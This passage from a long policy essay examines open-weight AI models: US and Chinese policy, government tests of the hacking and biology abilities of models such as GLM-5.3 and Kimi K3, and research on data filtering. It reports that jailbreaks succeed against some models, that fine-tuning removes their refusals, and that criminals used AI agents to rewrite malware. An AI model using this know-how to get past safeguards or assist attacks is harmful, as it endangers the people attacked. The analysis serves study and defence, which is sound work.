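DoorDash and SpaceX, which has since bought Anysphere, had both signed the July letter. Their support for open weights was partly a defence of tools they already used. In September, Reuters found that a US federal website was also using an open-weight model, made by Alibaba, to help people search proposed regulations.

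In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a milder measure than either bill, a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage reliance on the models without angering industry or Beijing. Officials had not decided whether to go ahead.

None of these proposals would stop an American developer from publishing a dangerous model. Other bills could, depending on their details. The Congressional Research Service mentions proposed legislation that would require evaluations of some AI models before deployment, and it asks Congress to consider whether voluntary cooperation is enough. Such a law would give regulators a chance to block an open release before it became permanent.

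The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* instead proposes a bargain with developers. Gupta, Fuller and Speer note that leading American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security and against distillation. They propose granting it to companies that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of the risks. Businesses could then plan around American models and would have less need for Chinese ones. The schedule is the proposal's weak point, because if a model failed its tests shortly before a promised release, the company's antitrust protection and its customers' plans would both depend on the model passing a second assessment.

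### Beijing's support, and its second thoughts

China's government has supported open models more consistently. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its Action Plan, Beijing released a plan for global AI governance that favoured open-source cooperation and wider access for developing countries. Chinese officials often describe AI as a public good for all humankind.

The policy also suits Chinese companies. Z.ai's director of product, Zixuan Li, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in November 2025 that publishing weights was a way to contribute to research and win acceptance abroad. According to Uren, Li thought Z.ai had to be open for the time being if it wanted people to use its models. A foreign company that might hesitate to send its data to a server in Beijing can run a Chinese open model on its own machines.

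Chinese authorities have also acknowledged the risks. In September 2025 the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued a second version of its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. It warns that AI could help people obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and treats the misuse of open-source models as a risk that developers should address. Its advice is general, and it does not specify what a company should do if a model looks too dangerous to publish. The framework that Z.ai and Concordia AI released in November 2026 is more specific, but it is also voluntary.

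By July 2026, Beijing was reportedly considering restricting exports of new open-weight models. Uren thought this was predictable, arguing that a government that values public order would eventually stop its companies from publishing ever more powerful hacking tools with removable safeguards. That is plausible, but Beijing might have other reasons, such as keeping its best technology from competitors or having something to bargain with. Any of these motives would make the supply of Chinese open models less dependable than their American users assume.

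### Developers change their minds

Companies changed their policies about as often as governments did, and they seldom gave safety as the main reason.

Meta moved furthest from openness. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued in an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that keeping American models closed would not keep them from China, which was good at espionage, and would mostly disadvantage start-ups and universities. A year later he wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. By July 2026 Meta was deciding model by model whether to release weights. It sold access to Muse Spark 1.1 as a closed model, but it planned to release the weights of version 1.2 and also had an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer.

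OpenAI moved the other way, though not as far. In January 2025, days after R1 appeared, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that open source was not the top priority. When OpenAI released gpt-oss that August, Altman welcomed the prospect of people around the world building on open AI made in the United States and based on democratic values. OpenAI still kept its most capable models closed. The dates are consistent with the cynical view that it published weights only when a Chinese competitor had already made weights of similar quality free.

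Mistral went back and forth on whether to publish the weights of its best models. The French company made its name in September 2023 by posting a link to the weights of its first model with hardly any explanation. In February 2024 it launched its best model, Mistral Large, as a paid service and announced a partnership with Microsoft. It continued to publish smaller models, and in December 2025 it published the weights of its flagship again, with Mistral Large 3. Mistral has reason to charge for its best models because it needs revenue, but it may have trouble finding buyers while Chinese competitors offer theirs for free.

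Chinese developers such as Alibaba feel the same pressure. Alibaba has published dozens of Qwen models in many sizes but offered its largest, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, only through its own services. The free models attract developers, some of whom Alibaba can then charge for its strongest model or for cloud computing.

Nvidia's interest in openness is steadier, because it sells chips to whoever runs the models. It has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. Investors like Nvidia may keep funding American open models when developers can't make money from them. The supply would then depend on one company's sales strategy, which would slightly weaken the argument that openness avoids single points of failure.

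### What "safe" came to mean

In 2023, people judging the safety of an open model usually asked what somebody could do with it. Over the next three years, American officials increasingly asked who had made it. The Congressional Research Service describes a related shift, from making AI behave in line with human values under Biden to protecting the country from attacks and other threats under Trump.

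The change had real causes. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can easily switch to a cheaper model, so its figures probably exaggerate China's share of all AI use. But they show what many developers choose when price matters. The Manhattan Institute also cites independent tests in which Chinese models were much easier than American ones to trick or hijack. Several Chinese models wrote less secure code for some users than for others.

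The trouble is that "safe from China" covers several worries, and a measure that helps with one may do nothing for another:

| Measure | Dependence on Chinese suppliers | Hidden faults in Chinese models | Criminal misuse of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on federal purchases | Less in government | Fewer in government | No effect |
| Public disclosure by companies | Perhaps somewhat less | Customers can ask questions | No effect |
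| More American open models | Less, if they are good and cheap | Fewer, if users switch | Possibly more |
| Compulsory tests of all capable models | Little effect | Tests may find some | Less, if China takes part |

Dependence is also less of a problem with open models than with closed ones. If Beijing cut off the supply, Airbnb could keep using its copy of Qwen while it looked for another model, whereas Fable 5's customers were cut off without warning.

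Competition with China gave supporters of openness their most effective political argument, that Chinese companies will publish their models even if American ones hold back. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to keep capable models from malicious people elsewhere. This is the marginal-risk argument applied to competition between countries, and he is probably right about models that are no better than the Chinese ones already available.

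The same argument supports secrecy for a model that is well ahead of China's. Publishing it would give away America's lead to Chinese laboratories and the Chinese army, along with everybody else. So a person who worried only about China would want American companies to publish models about as good as the best Chinese ones and keep anything better to themselves. OpenAI did something close to this with gpt-oss. The drawback of this as a safety policy is that the limit would rise with each Chinese release.

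An agreement with Beijing could set a fixed limit. NTIA recognized in 2024 that restrictions would need international support, and MacCarthy suggests seeking it by letting any model, open or closed, into the American market if its developer passes the same safety tests. Chinese companies want American customers, so this might give them and their government a reason to cooperate. But the United States has reportedly excused Meta from a test, so it can hardly ask Moonshot to take the same one.

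## How much danger have open models added?

A model adds to the danger only if it can help with an attack, somebody uses it for one, and the attack does harm. Researchers can measure a model's abilities fairly well by testing it. Use is harder to observe, because the developer of a downloaded model can't see what people do with it. Harm is often obvious, but victims seldom find out whether the attacker used a model, or which one. There are therefore many good figures on the abilities of open models, but few on how people have used them or what harm resulted.

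### How far open models trail in hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, and the best performers have always been closed. In July 2026 it published its first estimate of how far the open ones lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tests two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and matches them with closed models that had scored about the same. If an open model from June performs like a closed model from February, it lags by four months.

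One part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of compiled software does. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little experience of security, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

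The other part used simulated networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was about as old as Opus 4.5 and had not been among the best models at hacking.

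AISI therefore estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had given 6 to 10 months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. The evidence for this is fairly thin, since the new estimate comes from only two models. AISI is also less confident in the results from the networks, because it has only a few of them and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

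The test networks are also easier to attack than real ones, because nobody defends them and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. This raises the results of open and closed models alike, so it matters less for measuring the lag between them than for estimating what GLM-5.2 could do to a bank.

For ordinary crime, price may matter more than a few months' lag. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs on the short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. At those rates, $1,000 buys 80 tasks from Opus 4.5 or about 3,500 from V4-Pro, a big difference to someone trying the same simple attack on thousands of small businesses. But these are the prices the developers advertise for their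 own services. A criminal who ran the model privately would have to rent or buy the hardware, and might pay more.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), also puts the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6. The two institutes used different sets of tests, so their agreement gives the result some support.

The best closed models had improved by then. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks on software by itself, and offered it only to selected partners. CAISI compared it with GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a test that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The model gets a flawed version of the program and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can.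 GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks and Mythos Preview 57%. So in June an open model could do what closed models had done in February, but it was still far behind the closed model announced in April.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the next open model to worry officials. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) evaluated it jointly and published their first results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They compared it with GLM-5.2 and with the most capable American models on ExploitBench and The Last Ones:

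| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the program, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. Its safeguards did nothing to stop it during the tests.

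The table exaggerates the practical advantage a criminal gets from using a closed model. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block hacking requests, to measure their full ability. Someone who opens an ordinary account gets the version with the filters on. Anybody can use K3, which scored 32%, but the unfiltered version that scored 76% is mostly limited to people the developers have vetted.

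K3 did much better on general tests than on hacking, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests an explanation. If Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Claude, as the White House alleged, the training data would include few examples of advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block those requests. If so, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones.

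Other measurements give this theory mixed support. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open models have been about four months behind in general ability since January 2026, and six to seven months behind in hacking. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which was about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. A developer can also train a model in hacking directly, without copying anyone, as Z.ai did with the model after GLM-5.2.

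### GLM-5.3

Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise security tasks in a controlled environment to make it better at finding flaws. Axios reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.ai published the weights around the end of August, after the delay already described.

On 17 September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's more alarming assessment in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete attacks by itself. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (about 14%). A difference that small could easily be chance.

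Anthropic had an interest in finding that a Chinese open model had matched Mythos Preview. The result supported its business of selling closed models and its earlier decision to restrict Mythos Preview for fear that other developers would soon match it. Fasano and colleagues also reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. A company that chooses and runs the tests on a competitor's model has many chances to favour itself, even unintentionally. Fasano and colleagues did acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities could also help defenders.

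Testers with less at stake agree that GLM-5.3 is a big improvement on earlier open models. Japan's AI Safety Institute found its ability to write attack code more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, although it still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions, which would be a problem for criminals as well as honest users.

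Not all the evidence supports the claim that GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index that combines several hacking tests. It places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, in early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Both results could be right. GLM-5.3 may be nearly as good as Mythos Preview at turning a flaw into a working attack but well behind it at other parts of hacking, such as working through a large network.

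### The preparation window

The lag between open and closed models gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have a dangerous capability, a developer can give people who maintain important software access to its model, so they can use it to find and fix flaws before an open model catches up.

Anthropic deliberately used the window with Mythos Preview, giving the model to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months later. If Anthropic is right that the two models are about equally good at building attacks, defenders had only that long. By Barry's measurement, they had a little longer.

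Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The ledger may be out of date, but maintainers seem to have used only a small part of their head start.

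Attackers can exploit the delay in the last step, getting a fix to users. Many projects, including the Firefox browser, develop their code in public, so anyone can read a repair and work out what was wrong before the next version reaches people's computers. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, describes how GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. In one case, visiting a website with Firefox was enough for an attacker to take files from the visitor's computer.

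A skilled human could have done this before, and a closed model could too if its filters didn't stop it. GLM-5.3 makes it cheaper and lets more people try. The finding also weakens the idea that a flaw is safe once it is patched, because for a while after a patch becomes public, it helps attackers more than users.

Some defenders can't do much with a window of a few months. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, also quoted in the article, calls that overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't, and he thinks the industry should not open-source dangerous abilities at all. Delangue's claim is more convincing for a large company with a security team.

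Lawfare disagrees with both and calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has something like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and focus on tightening security. The advice is sound even for people who want to restrict open weights, since a restriction that delays access by six months does little good if nobody uses the time to improve security. But six months is long enough to repair a lot of software, so the delay can still be useful.

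### Did the attacks come?

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) quotes what he wrote in early October 2026, when GLM-5.3 had been free to download for more than a month. He thought people had been wrong to describe Mythos Preview as a weapon that would destabilise society in the wrong hands, because GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of ability and little seemed to have changed. He argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, there would have been more security incidents, but the world would have been "more or less fine".

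He added, fairly, that people who warned about open models had made a prediction that events could prove false. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Blanco reports that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October.

But five or six weeks is a short test. Attackers need time to set up a new tool, victims may not notice a break-in for months, and a company that does notice may not tell anyone. Lambert could reasonably say the most dramatic predictions looked wrong, since a disaster of the kind Wiblin described would have been hard to miss, but he had much less evidence about whether ordinary crime had grown.

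Researchers then disclosed many critical flaws in widely used software during what security people called "Black October". The flaws included PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. At the end of the month, hackers stole billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

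On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that he wasn't a security expert. He said "fine" had been the wrong word, or at least too cheerful for people who hadn't expected a turbulent period. He now gave more credit to those who had calmly predicted a new era of instability. Technology companies were having to work very hard to keep people safe, but he still distinguished this from public infrastructure failing, which wasn't happening.

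Black October was evidence of ability, since a disclosed flaw shows that somebody, perhaps with a model's help, found a weakness. Usually that person is a defender, and the disclosure comes with a fix. Lambert points out that an attacker who knows of a flaw still needs several other things to go right. With the Firefox attack, for instance, the victim has to visit the attacker's website.

By mid-November, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to VulnCheck figures reported in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which implies roughly 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026 and fewer than 700 in 2025. So attackers are probably exploiting more flaws, though VulnCheck's figures don't measure how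 much harm each one did.

None of this evidence shows that open models caused the harm. VulnCheck credits AI in general, and defenders using closed models did much of the searching for vulnerabilities, as in Project Glasswing. Lambert names no attack from October that depended on an open model.

The Binance theft doesn't show how much danger open models have added either. The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) puts the loss at about $6.3 billion. The thieves hijacked an AI tool, but it belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

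Nobody has therefore shown whether GLM-5.3 has caused serious damage. Lambert's original argument was strongest against people who expected an immediate catastrophe. A gradual increase in break-ins, spread over thousands of victims who never learn how they were attacked, would produce evidence very much like that seen in the autumn of 2026.

### The attacks that people can document used closed models

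The best-documented cases of criminals and spies using AI involve a closed developer's products. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, a case of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos.

In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, and rewrote the malware whenever a product detected it. The group copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone parts. It also broke into a North African government's technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records.

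Other cases involved people whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into an airline's systems holding records of tens of millions of passengers. In another break-in, they collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. One attacker spent roughly three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a victim.

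Ability, use and damage are all present here, with models that their developer could monitor. This is good evidence that closed access did not prevent serious crime. The stolen key also shows a limit of vetting, since a thief can use the account of a customer who has already passed the checks.

Anthropic could write the report because it saw the requests and could connect them to victims. Z.ai can't see the requests people send to copies of GLM-5.3 that they run themselves. Counting documented cases is therefore a poor way to compare open and closed models, because the public record will always contain more attacks with closed ones, even if criminals use both equally.

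The report offers some indirect evidence about open models. According to AISI, GLM-5.2 hacks about as well as Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Anthropic doesn't say which version of Claude each attacker used, but all of them used models below its top tier. Since June 2026, anybody has been able to download a model of roughly the same ability. If Claude helped a small group rob dozens of companies, GLM-5.2 probably could too, and nobody could cut the group off by closing its account. Saxe expects criminals to work this way, supervising teams of privately run hacking agents. His forecast is an inference, but a fairly modest one given Anthropic's cases.

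An attacker whom Anthropic cuts off can switch to an open model, so open weights make catching attackers less useful. For attackers who are never caught, an open model adds little unless it is cheaper or better. Many criminals seem to have preferred Claude even when weaker open models were free. They may have wanted the best or most convenient tool and been willing to risk losing access to it. That preference could change as open models improve.

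### What is known about biology

The evidence about biological weapons is thinner, and most of it measures ability only indirectly. AISI warns that its hacking results don't show how models perform at other skills, so we can't assume that the lag of four to seven months in hacking also holds for biology.

CAISI compared GLM-5.2's responses to a set of sensitive biological questions with those of other models. GLM-5.2 answered more questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured willingness to answer and did not score accuracy, so a model that confidently gave wrong instructions would have looked more dangerous than one that refused. The figures are also a minimum for GLM-5.2's willingness, since people who have the weights can remove its refusals.

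Other tests check whether a model knows the right answer. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way and found its biological ability at most slightly ahead of other open models. Even with a correct answer, someone trying to make a virus would still have to understand it, get the materials and do the laboratory work, often failing many times.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic code. Some could use AI models and the rest only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was clear enough to rule out chance.

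That is the most direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners do lab work, and it suggests that scores on written tests overstate the help. But it is out of date, because the novices used models from mid-2025 and open models have since passed that level. A repeat with a 2026 model might produce a different result.

Anthropic lists biological misuse among the seven kinds of activity it disrupted, so some people have at least tried to misuse a closed model for biology. Nobody has comparable information about open models.

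The absence of a catastrophe is much weaker evidence of safety in biology than in hacking. Suppose that open models had raised the yearly chance of a terrible biological attack tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. A year without an attack would then be 99% likely instead of 99.9%, so one such year would be almost no evidence for either figure. Computer break-ins happen every day, so a tenfold increase would show up quickly. Estimates of the danger open models add in biology therefore have to rely on tests of ability and on judgements about how many people would use that ability. Amodei and his critics disagree about that number, which no one has measured.

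### Abuse images and deepfakes

The clearest damage from open models comes from image generators, which receive far less attention than hacking. The evidence is better partly because making the image is most or all of the harm, with no break-in needed afterwards. It is also better because people often share the adapted models publicly, where researchers can count them.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable models adapted to produce pictures of a particular person. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% of the models depicted women, from celebrities to people with small followings on Instagram, and many were meant to make sexual images. Adapting a model took as few as 20 photographs of the victim.

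These models could not exist in this form without open weights, because people made them by further training image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The link to openness is therefore much firmer here than in hacking. But the figures measure use only roughly, since someone who downloads a model may never run it or may make thousands of pictures with it. No one knows how many of those pictures reached the victim or her acquaintances.

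Sexual images of children are harder to count, because offenders hide them. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, found that members of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. The charity's analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged that nearly 3,000 broke British law. They warned that offenders could download everything they needed and produce as many images as they liked offline, where nobody could detect it.

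The foundation also found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Its analysts believed that offenders were adapting freely available video models. This is an informed judgement rather than a count, because the videos aren't labelled with the model that made them. But offenders have an obvious reason to avoid a service that checks requests and keeps records.

Closed models can do this kind of harm too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the New Year of 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Grok's image generator ran on xAI's own servers, so the company could have blocked these requests from the start. The tool was also part of a large social network, so the network's users didn't have to look for it.

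Open weights are therefore not the only cause of the problem, and a careless closed developer may add more images in a fortnight than a specialist forum does in years. But a closed developer can restrict a feature for everyone, as xAI did after a public outcry. Civitai, a popular site for sharing adapted image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. This made them harder to find, but people who had already downloaded one could keep using it.

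## Can safeguards survive the release of the weights?

If a developer could publish a model without its dangerous abilities, much of the dispute over open weights would disappear. A hospital could keep its own copy, and a terrorist would gain little from having one. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, but none can be perfect. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. At best, a safeguard can make this too slow, expensive or difficult for most people.

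### Why refusals are easy to undo

A language model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it processes trillions of words. Developers then use far fewer examples to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. This later training mostly affects when the model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge itself in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research that calls the result a "wrapper" around the model's underlying abilities.

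A closed developer can accept shallow safety training because it has other defences, such as filters and the power to close accounts. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the filters and train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. Casper and colleagues report that ordinary safety training has consistently failed within dozens of steps of further training, where each step is a small adjustment of the weights based on a handful of examples. Even an attack lasting thousands of steps might cost only tens of dollars.

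Safeguards can also fail by accident. A company that trains an open model on its own harmless documents may weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

Most people who want a model without safeguards can download one. In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper estimated that Hugging Face had about 7,000 models with their safeguards removed.

Some open models refuse very little in the first place. The non-profit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible military uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Safeguards on closed models fail too. Another non-profit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects, for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.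 But xAI and Google can block such prompts once they know about them.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A model can't reveal what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues, who came from the research group EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this idea on biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design but different training data, because the team had filtered out some documents:

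1. A program searched every document for terms linked to biological threats. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern, and the team kept them.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, judged the remaining documents and decided which to drop.

The strictest version skipped the second step and removed every document flagged in the first, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

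The team tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless on its own. The questions first needed some cleaning up, because always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. On a harder version, in which a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no loss of ability in subjects other than biology.

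The team then tested whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models were still substantially resistant at the end, and their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models given safeguards after the main training. Training on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the safeguards added to the other models.

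This is the best result so far for any safeguard built into open weights, but 10,000 steps is not a high barrier. The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which would cost perhaps $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They think finding the right text would be harder. Their attack used a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents from a project that cost more than $200,000. They estimate that assembling a similar collection might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and that truly dangerous material would be even harder to obtain.

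That would stop most of the disturbed individuals Amodei worries about. It would be less of an obstacle to a well-funded group, which could then share the retrained model. O'Brien and colleagues also say that nobody really knows how much dangerous text an attacker would need.

### Where filtering fails

The filtered models could still use dangerous information that somebody gave them. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would struggle with, and supplied the summary of a scientific paper containing each answer. With the summaries, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one performed well. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. This is only partly reassuring, because a beginner may find a paper without understanding it, and language models are good at explaining difficult papers.

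Filtering also works better for some dangers than for others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it suits precise knowledge, which appears in only a small number of documents. A model's tendency to insult people or comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular fact. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing toxic text than unfiltered ones.

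Nor has filtering worked every time in biology. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers found one form of it ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filtering may matter a great deal, but developers rarely publish them. (Their favourable view of *Deep Ignorance* is not independent, since Casper and O'Brien led that study.)

It is also uncertain whether filtering would work as well on larger models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 400 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models tend to learn more from each document, so they might learn more from the few that a filter misses. O'Brien and colleagues also tested only whether the models could answer multiple-choice questions, which is very different from helping somebody in a laboratory.

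### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI applied a version of this idea to one of the world's largest open models. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company noticed that this training was steadily making the model better at attacking software. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the model's practice exercises. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

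Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removals. In each task, the model had to turn a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, into a working attack, and it had three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
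| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the further training would have raised K3's score by about 57 points, and the removals reduced that gain by fewer than ten points. The released model is still far better at writing attacks than the one that worried officials in July.

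One likely reason is that hacking relies on general programming skill, so the ordinary programming tasks taught much of it. Another is that Moonshot started with K3, which had already been pretrained, so K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, kept the dangerous material out from the beginning. The experiment is good evidence that late removals do little to reduce hacking ability, but it doesn't show what filtering from the start would do. Moonshot also scored the model as released, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lost skill more training could restore.

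The company produced these figures using its own test. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports an outside evaluation, in which K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. No open-weight model had reached that level before, though neither model completed the hardest network. The institute had no version without the removals to compare, so K3.1 Pro might have done better still with the missing material.

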